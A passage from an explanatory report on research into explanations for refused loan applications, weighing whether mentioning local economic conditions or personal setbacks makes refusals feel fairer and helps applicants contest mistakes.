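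Many people with a good case may never ask for their circumstances to be considered. *Contestability on the Margins*, from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, examined how marginalised people dealt with refusals of housing assistance in the northeastern US and rural southern India. These decisions did not involve algorithms. People needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but an explanation alone was not enough because they also faced barriers such as fear and a lack of legal knowledge. Applying for a loan is different from applying for public help, but the duty in Regulation B also depends on people knowing that they can ask.

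Maria's lender could say in its refusal letters: "If losing a job, illness or another event affected your credit record, you can ask us to consider it. Here is what to send." More people would then write in, and the lender would spend more on reviews, but applicants would depend less on already knowing an obscure section of Regulation B.

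## Do explanations with context feel fairer to applicants?

Many refused applicants will never ask for a review, so they can judge the lender only by the letter. Mentioning the factory closure in Maria's letter can't get her the loan, but it might make the refusal easier to accept. Experiments on refused loans show fairly consistently that people want reasons and a way to respond, but they provide much less evidence about whether people want to read about their local economy.

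### A strong claim from seven interviews

In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) claims that explanations with context feel fairer to applicants, and calls explanations that cover local economic conditions and individual circumstances pivotal for trust. Sunny recruited seven people through neighbours and friends: four students, a retiree, a graphic designer and someone who worked in marketing. Each made ten applications to a simulated loan system, entering details such as age, sex, income and the amount they wanted. After each decision, the system either gave no explanation or provided a list of the most important features, a longer text with "contextual information", or a chance to ask questions. A small language model, Llama 3.2, wrote the texts. Sunny interviewed the participants about the experience.

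The main support for the claim is a remark by the retiree, who said that "Real life is more than numbers" and that they would "just talk to someone at the Bank". The remark doesn't mention the local economy, and the retiree wanted a conversation, which a better letter would not provide. The other participants whom Sunny quotes wondered instead whether 85% accuracy was any good, what a confidence score meant, and whether they could shorten the explanations.

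The interview questions covered whether the explanations were relevant and how to make them more useful, but not the participant's area or recent setbacks. Sunny then sorted the answers using an existing checklist of qualities of a good explanation, which groups context with other qualities that concern the user's needs. An explanation can meet someone's needs without mentioning the economy, so a comment filed under "context" is weak evidence that people want to hear about local unemployment. The system also seems to have had little local context to offer, since none of the inputs Sunny lists would show where an applicant lived or whether they had lost a job.

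Sunny acknowledges that the sample was very small, that the interviews ended while new themes were still appearing, and that the software worked poorly, and warns against generalising the findings. The claim about local conditions is reasonable to test, but these interviews did not test it.

### Reasons and appeals

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger experiment that measured two kinds of perceived fairness. Informational fairness is the sense that a lender has given adequate and honest information about a decision. Procedural fairness is the sense that the process was consistent and unbiased, and that applicants could give their own account.

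In the experiment, 267 people read about Kim, whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Everyone saw which ten pieces of information the bank had asked for. The rest of the story varied:

- **Explanation:** Kim received none, or received the weight of each item and three counterfactuals, such as approval with an income 10% higher.
- **Human oversight:** The AI system decided alone, or an employee decided when the system was unsure.
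- **Appeal:** Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a human for a fresh decision based on the original information.

With the two loan purposes, this made 24 versions, each with about 11 readers.

Explanations raised informational fairness, and both kinds of appeal raised procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. In an exploratory analysis, people rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved. The purpose of the loan made no detectable difference to these results.

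Procedural fairness was also more closely tied to people's ratings of overall fairness. An extra point for procedural fairness went with 0.87 points more overall fairness, compared with 0.27 points for informational fairness. If a lender can make only one improvement, this favours a proper appeal over a better letter. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because people gave all three ratings in the same questionnaire, so a general good or bad impression could have influenced them all.

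Readers who saw the explanation were also more likely to agree that the bank had tailored its information to Kim. The explanation contained only weights and targets based on Kim's application, with nothing about why Kim's income or credit score was too low. So a letter can seem tailored to an applicant even when it leaves out their personal circumstances.

### Equal treatment or individual circumstances?

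Yurrita and colleagues also asked what would have made the process fairer. Of the 267 participants, 17 wanted the bank to consider individual circumstances, 44 discussed the advantages and drawbacks of a standard process that treats everyone equally, and 47 wanted a way to discuss the case with a human.

One answer came close to describing Maria. The participant wrote that many people had lost their jobs in the pandemic through "no fault of their own", and that many had ended up with unpaid bills and debts. The participant thought the refusal would not really be fair if this had happened to Kim.

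The share of people who care about circumstances may be far higher than 17 out of 267. The questions were optional and did not mention job loss or illness, so people had to think of these for themselves. People can also support both uniform criteria and attention to circumstances. One participant thought it fair to use the same factors for everyone, but still wanted the bank to consider more personal information in some cases.

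Some participants valued uniformity. One called the process very fair because "all applicants are assessed using the same list of criteria". The explanation made people more likely to consider the process consistent, perhaps because they could see those criteria. A letter that dwells on Maria's town might weaken this impression by suggesting that people elsewhere face different rules. The lender could try to prevent this by adding that it applied the same pass mark to everyone.

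Kim's case may have made participants more likely to want a discussion. The bank would have approved a loan just 5% smaller, and some participants thought a human would have overlooked such a small gap. Maria is 54 points short, so people might be less sympathetic to an exception for her, or might want to know more about the layoff before deciding.

### An appeal without much of a voice

Appeals improved procedural fairness, but people still did not think Kim had much of a say. The table shows average ratings from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

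| Kim had | No appeal | New information, same system | Fresh decision by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

What the appeals mainly improved was the sense that Kim could get a wrong decision corrected.

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that an appeal may work better as a dialogue, since many participants wanted Kim to be able to talk and negotiate with someone. They did not test this, but their experiment's design makes it plausible. When the AI system had made the original decision alone, one appeal sent new facts to the same software and the other gave a person the old file, so neither let Kim tell a person anything new. Kim could also speak only after the bank had decided, and the story ended before the result of the appeal, so participants never saw Kim's words make a difference.

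The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly in procedural fairness, but each participant saw only one of them. In an earlier study by Lyons and colleagues, people who compared several procedures preferred an appeal that accepted new information. Maria's proposed review would combine both kinds of appeal, since an employee would read her layoff notice and could change the information the software used. A reply explaining what the employee had accepted might further strengthen Maria's sense of having a voice.

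### What older studies found about explanations

*‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four styles of explanation for fictional decisions about loans, insurance and other matters. The first listed how strongly each factor had counted for or against the person. The second gave counterfactuals, the third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave success rates for people who shared characteristics such as age and sex.

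In one online study, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. The style made little difference to most ratings. In another study, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and the style did affect their ratings. They rated the comparison with a past customer as less fair than the counterfactual. Someone with one refusal letter is closer to the first group, so a lender that tests several drafts side by side may overestimate how much its choice will matter to applicants. But someone who applies to several lenders may well compare their letters.

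Binns and colleagues also asked 19 people to think aloud about such cases in a laboratory. Several noticed what the system had left out. One pointed out that nobody knew why a man called John had failed to repay a loan, and that he might have become terminally ill. Another complained that automated decisions left "no sense of negotiation" and thought the bank should know more about its customers.

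Two of the study's findings suggest that local context could backfire. Some participants objected to judging a person by what had happened to someone else. They might also dislike a letter comparing Maria with her neighbours, although the letter would describe neighbours who had succeeded, while the study used a past customer to justify a bad outcome. Participants also tended to see a decision as undeserved when it rested on something outside the person's control. Mentioning the closure would remind Maria that the missed payment she was refused for may not have been her fault. She could reasonably feel worse treated than if the letter had left the closure out.

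In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) tested how much information people want. They collected 397 responses to home loan refusals by an automated system. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 5, and each row adds something to the one above it.

| What people saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 |
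| The factors used | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| A ranking of the factors | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The list of factors by itself made no significant difference. Many people wanted to know how the lender had used the factors and why it had chosen them. The full explanation raised informational fairness by almost a point, but trust by only half a point.

An explanation can make people feel better informed but trust the system less if they learn something they dislike. For example, some participants distrusted the system because they could see that it considered gender, even though gender was the least important factor. Applicants might likewise trust a lender less if it disclosed a penalty for county unemployment, but that would be a poor reason to hide the penalty.

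### How people react to place

The same loan system's only feature related to place was whether the property was in an urban, semi-urban or rural area. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) piloted the experiment with 58 people in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*. Many called the property's area an inappropriate factor. Some also disliked a counterfactual based on it, and one wrote, "It shouldn't matter where the property is located." The researchers urge caution about their numerical results because the sample was small.

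In a fifth of the comments on the counterfactuals in the 2022 study, participants questioned whether the suggested changes would help, especially changes to the area or to a co-applicant's income. One person asked, "Why would a rural area be more easily accepted?" Schoeffer and colleagues had told participants what changing the area would do, but not why. If a lender penalises county unemployment, telling applicants "your county's unemployment rate lowered your score" may prompt the same question.

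These comments don't show how people feel about local economic conditions, since a rural area can have low unemployment while an urban one has just lost its largest employer. Someone like Maria could also object to a penalty based on place and, without contradicting herself, still want the lender to make allowances for a local closure.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of features in *I think this is fair*. They asked people without AI expertise to examine a credit model trained on German data and choose the features on which it should not discriminate. Of the 26 people in the main analysis, 21 chose gender, 21 being a foreign worker, and 20 age. Twelve chose the number of dependants, the feature closest to caring duties.

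Three participants would have left certain features out of the model, such as gender, having a telephone and length of residence. Length of residence is how long someone has lived at an address, so this isn't evidence about local conditions either. It may still matter to people who have had to move for work after a closure.

The answers about dependants are more relevant to Maria. Three of the 30 participants wanted to compare approval rates only among applicants who were alike in some other important respect. One said a bank should look at salary or savings before holding a large number of dependants against someone. This is similar to asking a lender to consider a layoff when judging a missed payment, since in both cases one fact changes what another means. Another four participants thought a fair model should use whatever best shows an applicant's ability to repay. On that view, Maria's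 new wages would count and her old employer's closure might not. However, Luo and colleagues did not give participants a decision about themselves or compare explanations.

### Does useful advice feel fair?

In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (2024), Langer and Valera asked 138 participants to imagine that five banks had refused them a home loan. One letter gave no reason, two named a factor such as insufficient monthly income, and two gave advice to raise their income by 10% or ask for 10% less money.

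On a scale from 1 to 5, the average fairness rating was 2.1 for letters that gave no reason, 3.0 for those that named a factor and 3.3 for those that gave advice. Most of the gain came from naming a factor in a few words, such as "due to insufficient monthly income". Because everyone saw all five letters, the refusal without a reason may have looked worse than it would have alone. The letters with advice also revealed more about the decision, so it is unclear how much of their higher rating came from the advice being useful.

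Participants found the advice to borrow less easier to act on than the advice to earn more, but they did not rate it as significantly fairer, and it made the bank less attractive to them. Langer and Valera suggest that participants had imagined needing the full amount for a specific purpose. They propose letting applicants describe their situation so that the advice can fit it, but did not test this. Their result suggests that asking Maria only what she finds easiest to change might not be enough. She might find it easy to request a smaller loan but still resent the suggestion if she needs the full amount to repair her car.

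People may also differ in what they want from a letter. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of explanation in scenarios that included a refused loan, and found that how much people valued each type depended on the person and the setting. One type compares the applicant with a time in their own past when the outcome would have been different, which could suit someone who has had a setback. Suppose 14 months ago, just before the factory closed, Maria used 80% of her card limit but had at least 60 months in her job and 60 months without a missed payment. Her score would have been 500 + 120 − 80 + 60 = 600. The lender could write: "You would have passed 14 months ago. Since then, you have missed a payment and changed jobs."

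The letter would accurately reflect the formula, and Maria would recognise the period it describes. But it would not explain why she missed the payment, and she might find it cruel to read that she had been a good customer until the factory closed.

### Four meanings of context

Part of the difficulty in interpreting these studies is that "context" can mean quite different things. The table separates them.

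| Type of context | Example for Maria | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In the decision | The lender discounts a payment missed after a layoff. | Some participants asked for this kind of change, but none of these experiments tested it. |
| In the explanation | The letter describes unemployment in her county. | Sunny offered seven people "contextual information" but did not measure its effect separately. |
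| Tailored wording | The letter uses her own figures and gives her targets. | Several experiments tested such details and usually found higher ratings. |
| A chance to speak | She can send her account of the layoff and get a review. | Yurrita and colleagues found higher procedural fairness, but ratings for voice stayed negative. |

None of these studies compared a letter about the applicant's local economy with an otherwise identical letter that left it out, and none varied the state of that economy. The evidence for tailored wording can't replace such tests, since a letter can use all of Maria's figures without mentioning her town. Cheng and colleagues' polite letters also got higher fairness ratings, but polite wording doesn't show whether the lender had considered anyone's circumstances.

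The distinction also matters for interpreting what participants say. The retiree who wanted to talk to someone at the bank was asking for a chance to speak, while the participant who mentioned job losses in the pandemic wanted them to affect the decision. If a lender just added a paragraph about unemployment to its explanations, neither would get what they asked for.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people the same refusal with or without a sentence about county unemployment, with or without a layoff discount, and with or without an invitation to reply. Each person would see one of the eight resulting versions. The experiment would show, for example, whether the sentence makes the refusal feel fairer only when the lender has also applied a discount.

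It would need a reasonably large sample. A common rule of thumb for having an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is:

People per group = 16 × (spread of the ratings ÷ difference to detect)²

The "spread" is the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their average. It was about 1 point in Schoeffer and colleagues' 2022 study. To detect a difference of 0.3 points, researchers would need about 180 people who saw the sentence and 180 who didn't, and to detect 0.1 points they would need 1,600 in each group. Testing whether the sentence works differently alongside a discount would take even more people. Researchers should recruit in both struggling and prosperous counties, because a sentence about high unemployment will probably mean more to someone who has seen neighbours lose their jobs.

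### Imagined refusals

Most of these participants imagined a refusal or judged someone else's. Sunny's participants applied for loans in a simulation, and nobody in the other experiments lost a loan they needed. Yurrita and colleagues chose a fictional applicant because people tend to see a process as fairer when it gives them what they want. Using a fictional applicant makes the explanation's effect easier to measure, but leaves out much of what a refused applicant would feel.

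It is hard to know which way this biases the results. Langer and Valera think advice could matter more to people who face a real refusal. But someone who urgently needs money might care so much about the outcome that the wording hardly matters. A reader with a secure job may find a reference to a factory closure thoughtful, while someone who worked at the factory may find it patronising.

The online studies mostly recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and did not specifically seek people who had lost a job or who lived in a struggling area. Participants in the 2022 study by Schoeffer and colleagues were 26 on average, and nearly half were students. Just over half of Langer and Valera's participants had ever applied for a bank loan.

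The experiments were also short. Half of Yurrita and colleagues' participants finished in under eight minutes, whereas Maria may spend months following the advice in her letter. Langer and Valera warn that people may react especially badly if they follow a bank's advice and the bank refuses them again. A letter that gets high ratings on the day it arrives could therefore cause more resentment later, particularly if the lender raises its cut-off and following the advice is no longer enough.

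### When a letter feels fairer than it should

Suppose Maria's lender tests two sentences. One is "We know that unemployment in your county is 9% and that many families are having a hard time." The other is "Unemployment in your county is 9%. We did not use this in our decision." The first might well be rated fairer, because some readers would assume that the lender had made an allowance for this. A lender that chose its letters by ratings alone would then pick the more misleading sentence.

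In 2018, Binns and colleagues warned that an explanation could make a decision seem more just by exploiting people's biases. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a useful check in their 2022 study. When a system is untrustworthy, a good explanation should make people feel better informed and trust the system less. If explanations raise trust no matter how bad the system is, people are relying on it too much.

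Researchers could ask readers of Maria's letter whether the lender had taken county unemployment into account, then compare the fairness ratings of those who answered correctly with the rest. If only the mistaken readers rated the sympathetic letter as fairer, the lender should not use it. Few of the questions in these studies check what readers believe the lender considered. Most ask whether people feel informed, which is different from being able to notice that a lender has ignored something relevant. An experiment for the UK's financial regulator tested that ability more directly.

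## Do explanations help people notice that something relevant was ignored?

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could catch mistakes, whereas most of the studies so far asked how an explanation made them feel. In this experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, 8,860 UK adults judged five credit decisions, three of which were wrong. People who were shown more about how the algorithm had reached its decisions caught fewer of the mistakes, but felt more confident that they could challenge a mistake.

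### Five applications, three mistakes

Participants imagined applying for a credit card. For each application they saw a profile, which the researchers told them to treat as true, and a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for every correct answer. The algorithm was a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers had built it from credit files to predict who would miss a payment in the next 12 months.

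| Applicant | Decision | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No debts in collection or late payments, income £40,000 | Accepted | None |
| Four debts in collection, 96% of card limit in use, income £21,117 | Refused | None |
| No debts in collection, but the lender's data show one | Refused | Wrong data |
| One debt in collection, 11% of card limit in use, income £180,000 | Refused | Relied on the debt alone |
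| One late payment, 80% of card limit in use, income £280,000 | Refused | Ignored income |

Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation, at random, for all five applications:

- The data list showed all six items available to the algorithm, where each came from and the average for past applicants.
- The feature explanation showed only the items the algorithm had used for that person, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt.
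- The combined explanation added averages and sources to the feature explanation.
- The last kind added the exact rule to the combined explanation, such as refusing anyone with a debt in collection in the past 24 months.

The table gives the results for the data list and the difference, in percentage points, for each of the others.

| Result | Data list | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
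|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five applications | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one debt | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Called the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

More than 90% of people in every group accepted the two correct decisions, so the data list did not simply make people challenge everything. But the correct refusal was an easy case because the applicant had four debts in collection. People might have made more unjustified challenges to a borderline refusal.

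Between 83% and 85% of people who saw the other explanations could identify the algorithm's most important feature, compared with 67% of the data-list group. However, they were less likely than the data-list group to object when the algorithm relied on too little information.

Participants outside the data-list group were also worse at identifying what had gone wrong. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), 61% of the data-list participants who challenged the refusal that ignored income picked the right reason from a list, compared with 41 to 45% in the other groups. Combined with the challenge rates, these figures imply that about 31% of the data-list group both challenged the refusal and gave the right reason, compared with 14 to 16% of the others. This matters because the lender's message said that it would reconsider only for a valid reason. However, the figures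 for reasons are rougher than those for challenges because the list included two overlapping options, "ignored something important" and "relied too much on one thing".

### Why more explanation led to fewer challenges

One of two hypotheses that Belton and colleagues offer is that simple errors are easier to spot when there is less to read. In the case with wrong data, the data list had six rows, while the other explanations had only one, which contained the error.

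The other hypothesis is that explaining the algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule, and distracts them from asking whether the rule makes sense. The best evidence is a comparison of the two combined explanations, which differed only in whether they included the rule. Adding it reduced challenges from 71% to 59% when the algorithm had relied on one debt, and from 36% to 31% when it had ignored income. Belton and colleagues call their hypotheses speculative because they did not design the experiment to test them.

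A third possibility is that the wording of the messages accounts for some of the data list's advantage. Only the data list came with a warning that the algorithm did not always consider all the information shown. It also repeated the applicant's income of £280,000 beside the average of £43,166, whereas the other groups saw the income only in the profile. These differences can't explain the harm done by adding the rule, because neither group in that comparison saw the warning or the repeated income.

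### An ignored income and an unknown layoff

The data list worked by showing people information that the lender had but did not use. Maria's lender bases her score on three numbers. If it holds nothing else about her, a data list would show only those three, and nothing would appear to be missing. The explanation that did best in the experiment might therefore do little for someone whose lender never knew about her layoff.

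Unlike the participants, who had to find the ignored fact in an invented profile, Maria already knows that the factory closed. But she doesn't know whether her lender knew, and she may assume it did if the closure was in the news. A sentence such as "We do not know why you missed this payment" would correct that assumption and might prompt her to write to the lender. Nobody seems to have tested such a sentence.

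Belton and colleagues could mark answers right or wrong because they had their own predictions of who would miss payments. Most people would also expect an income of £280,000 to matter. Answers about a layoff can't yet be marked this way, because researchers have not established whether a payment missed after a layoff is a weaker sign of future trouble than other missed payments. An experiment could test whether people notice that a lender left out a layoff or a local slump, but not whether they are right to object.

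Challenging a decision was also unusually easy. Participants expected errors, earned money for finding them and only had to click a button. Maria would have to find her layoff notice and write a letter. But she actually needs the loan, so she might try harder. Belton and colleagues warn that their results may be specific to their scenarios and design.

### Bias behind a proxy

An explanation can also name a feature without revealing what it stands for. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people to predict whether applicants on a micro-lending website would repay on time. Participants saw 20 applicants, each with a model's prediction, and some also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

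The researchers had deliberately biased the model against women. In each round of ten applicants, it predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The model used gender directly for some participants and the applicant's university for others, and some of the universities were women's colleges.

The charts helped people recognise the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used the applicant's university. In both cases, people who saw the charts predicted on-time repayment for fewer women, so they followed the model's bias more closely. Participants who saw no charts relied on their own opinions of the colleges, while some who saw them took their view of the colleges from the model. One of them wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

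After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had favoured men, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. People who learned both facts became more likely to call the university model unfair. If they also had the charts, their own decisions became fairer than before. But giving people both the charts and the disclosures did not produce significantly fairer decisions than giving them neither. Some still deferred to the model, including one who wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

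These participants judged other people's applications, and the link between gender and repayment was artificial. A refused applicant would probably find a proxy harder to detect. If Maria's notice lists "postcode", she sees only her own case, so she can't compare it with other applicants' cases, and she isn't told who lives where.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from 48 people making parole decisions. People who saw graphics showing the model's bias decided more fairly than people who had unexplained predictions or no AI. However, the graphics did not significantly reduce over-reliance on the AI, and they made the software harder to use. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people need to be told about a bias directly rather than left to infer it from a list of features.

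### From noticing to objecting

Some refused applicants have no option but to object. In Arunkumar's tests, applicants could have reversed only 7 to 13 of the 30 refusals sampled from each set of eligibility rules by changing something within their control. The tests did not measure whether the language models' explanations made it clear when applicants could not reverse a refusal themselves.

Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations are a poor basis for objecting. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is out of date. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but an equally true one about something else would not. Huang and Grote recommend simply showing applicants their data. The FCA experiment supports this, since more than 90% of every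 group challenged the wrong entry when they could see it.

Another of their examples is closer to Maria's problem. A health model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has a blood disorder that leaves him with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't hold for him. To object, he has to know what the pattern is based on and why he is an exception. Maria would similarly have to argue that missed payments usually signal risk but hers resulted from a closure. A counterfactual would show her only that the missed payment mattered.

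Huang and Grote propose letting people put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. This would cost more and could expose private information or trade secrets. Maria also couldn't get an answer about her layoff this way, because her lender's formula has no input for one. The case worker might help more by telling her that the layoff is worth mentioning.

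*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls facts like the layoff "overruling evidence" if considering them would reverse the lender's decision. In the earlier invented example, the risk of default was 15% among people with a missed payment, but 10% among those who had missed it after a layoff. A lender that approves anyone below 12% would refuse Maria if it knew only about the missed payment, but approve her if it also knew about the layoff. The refusal followed correctly from what the lender knew, so even a perfect explanation of it would reveal no mistake.

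Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to be able to submit new evidence. They concede that a lender usually can't calculate how much an arbitrary new fact changes someone's risk, so the lender and the applicant may end up negotiating.

They would also tell applicants how often equally good models disagree about them. If 30 of 100 such models would approve someone and 70 would refuse, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, whichever answer is right. This could help someone near the cut-off but mislead Maria, because 100 models that lack information about layoffs might all refuse her, making the refusal look more reliable than it was.

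### The risk of a sympathetic letter

No experiment seems to have tested whether expressing sympathy about local hardship makes applicants accept a wrong refusal. The closest evidence concerns persuasive and reassuring explanations in other settings.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student had passed a course. All saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations led people to follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Participants were told after each answer whether they had been correct, feedback that refused applicants do not get.

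*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they reviewed staff schedules suggested by an AI. The reviewers valued the explanations, but looked at them instead of the schedule they were supposed to check. The explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted a schedule or how confident they felt, which suggests that people used them more as reassurance than as evidence.

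The earlier example, a sympathetic sentence about families having a hard time, could reassure Maria in the same way. She might then see no point in writing in about her layoff.

If a lender wrongly refused 1,000 people because it ignored something relevant, then at the rates in the FCA experiment, about 510 would challenge the refusal after seeing the data list, and about 310 after seeing the combined explanation with the rule. Fewer would do so in real life, where a challenge takes more than a click, but a similar gap would leave many people without loans they should have had.

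A lender could test for this by sending different letters at random and counting who asks for a review. It would also have to review a random sample of those who didn't ask, to find out how many would have succeeded. Suppose 100 people have a good case and 100 don't. A plain letter prompts 40 requests from the first group and 20 from the second, while a sympathetic letter prompts 25 and 15. A lender that counted only total requests would see them fall from 60 to 40 and might conclude that the sympathetic letter had satisfied more people, even though 15 fewer people with a good case had asked for a review.
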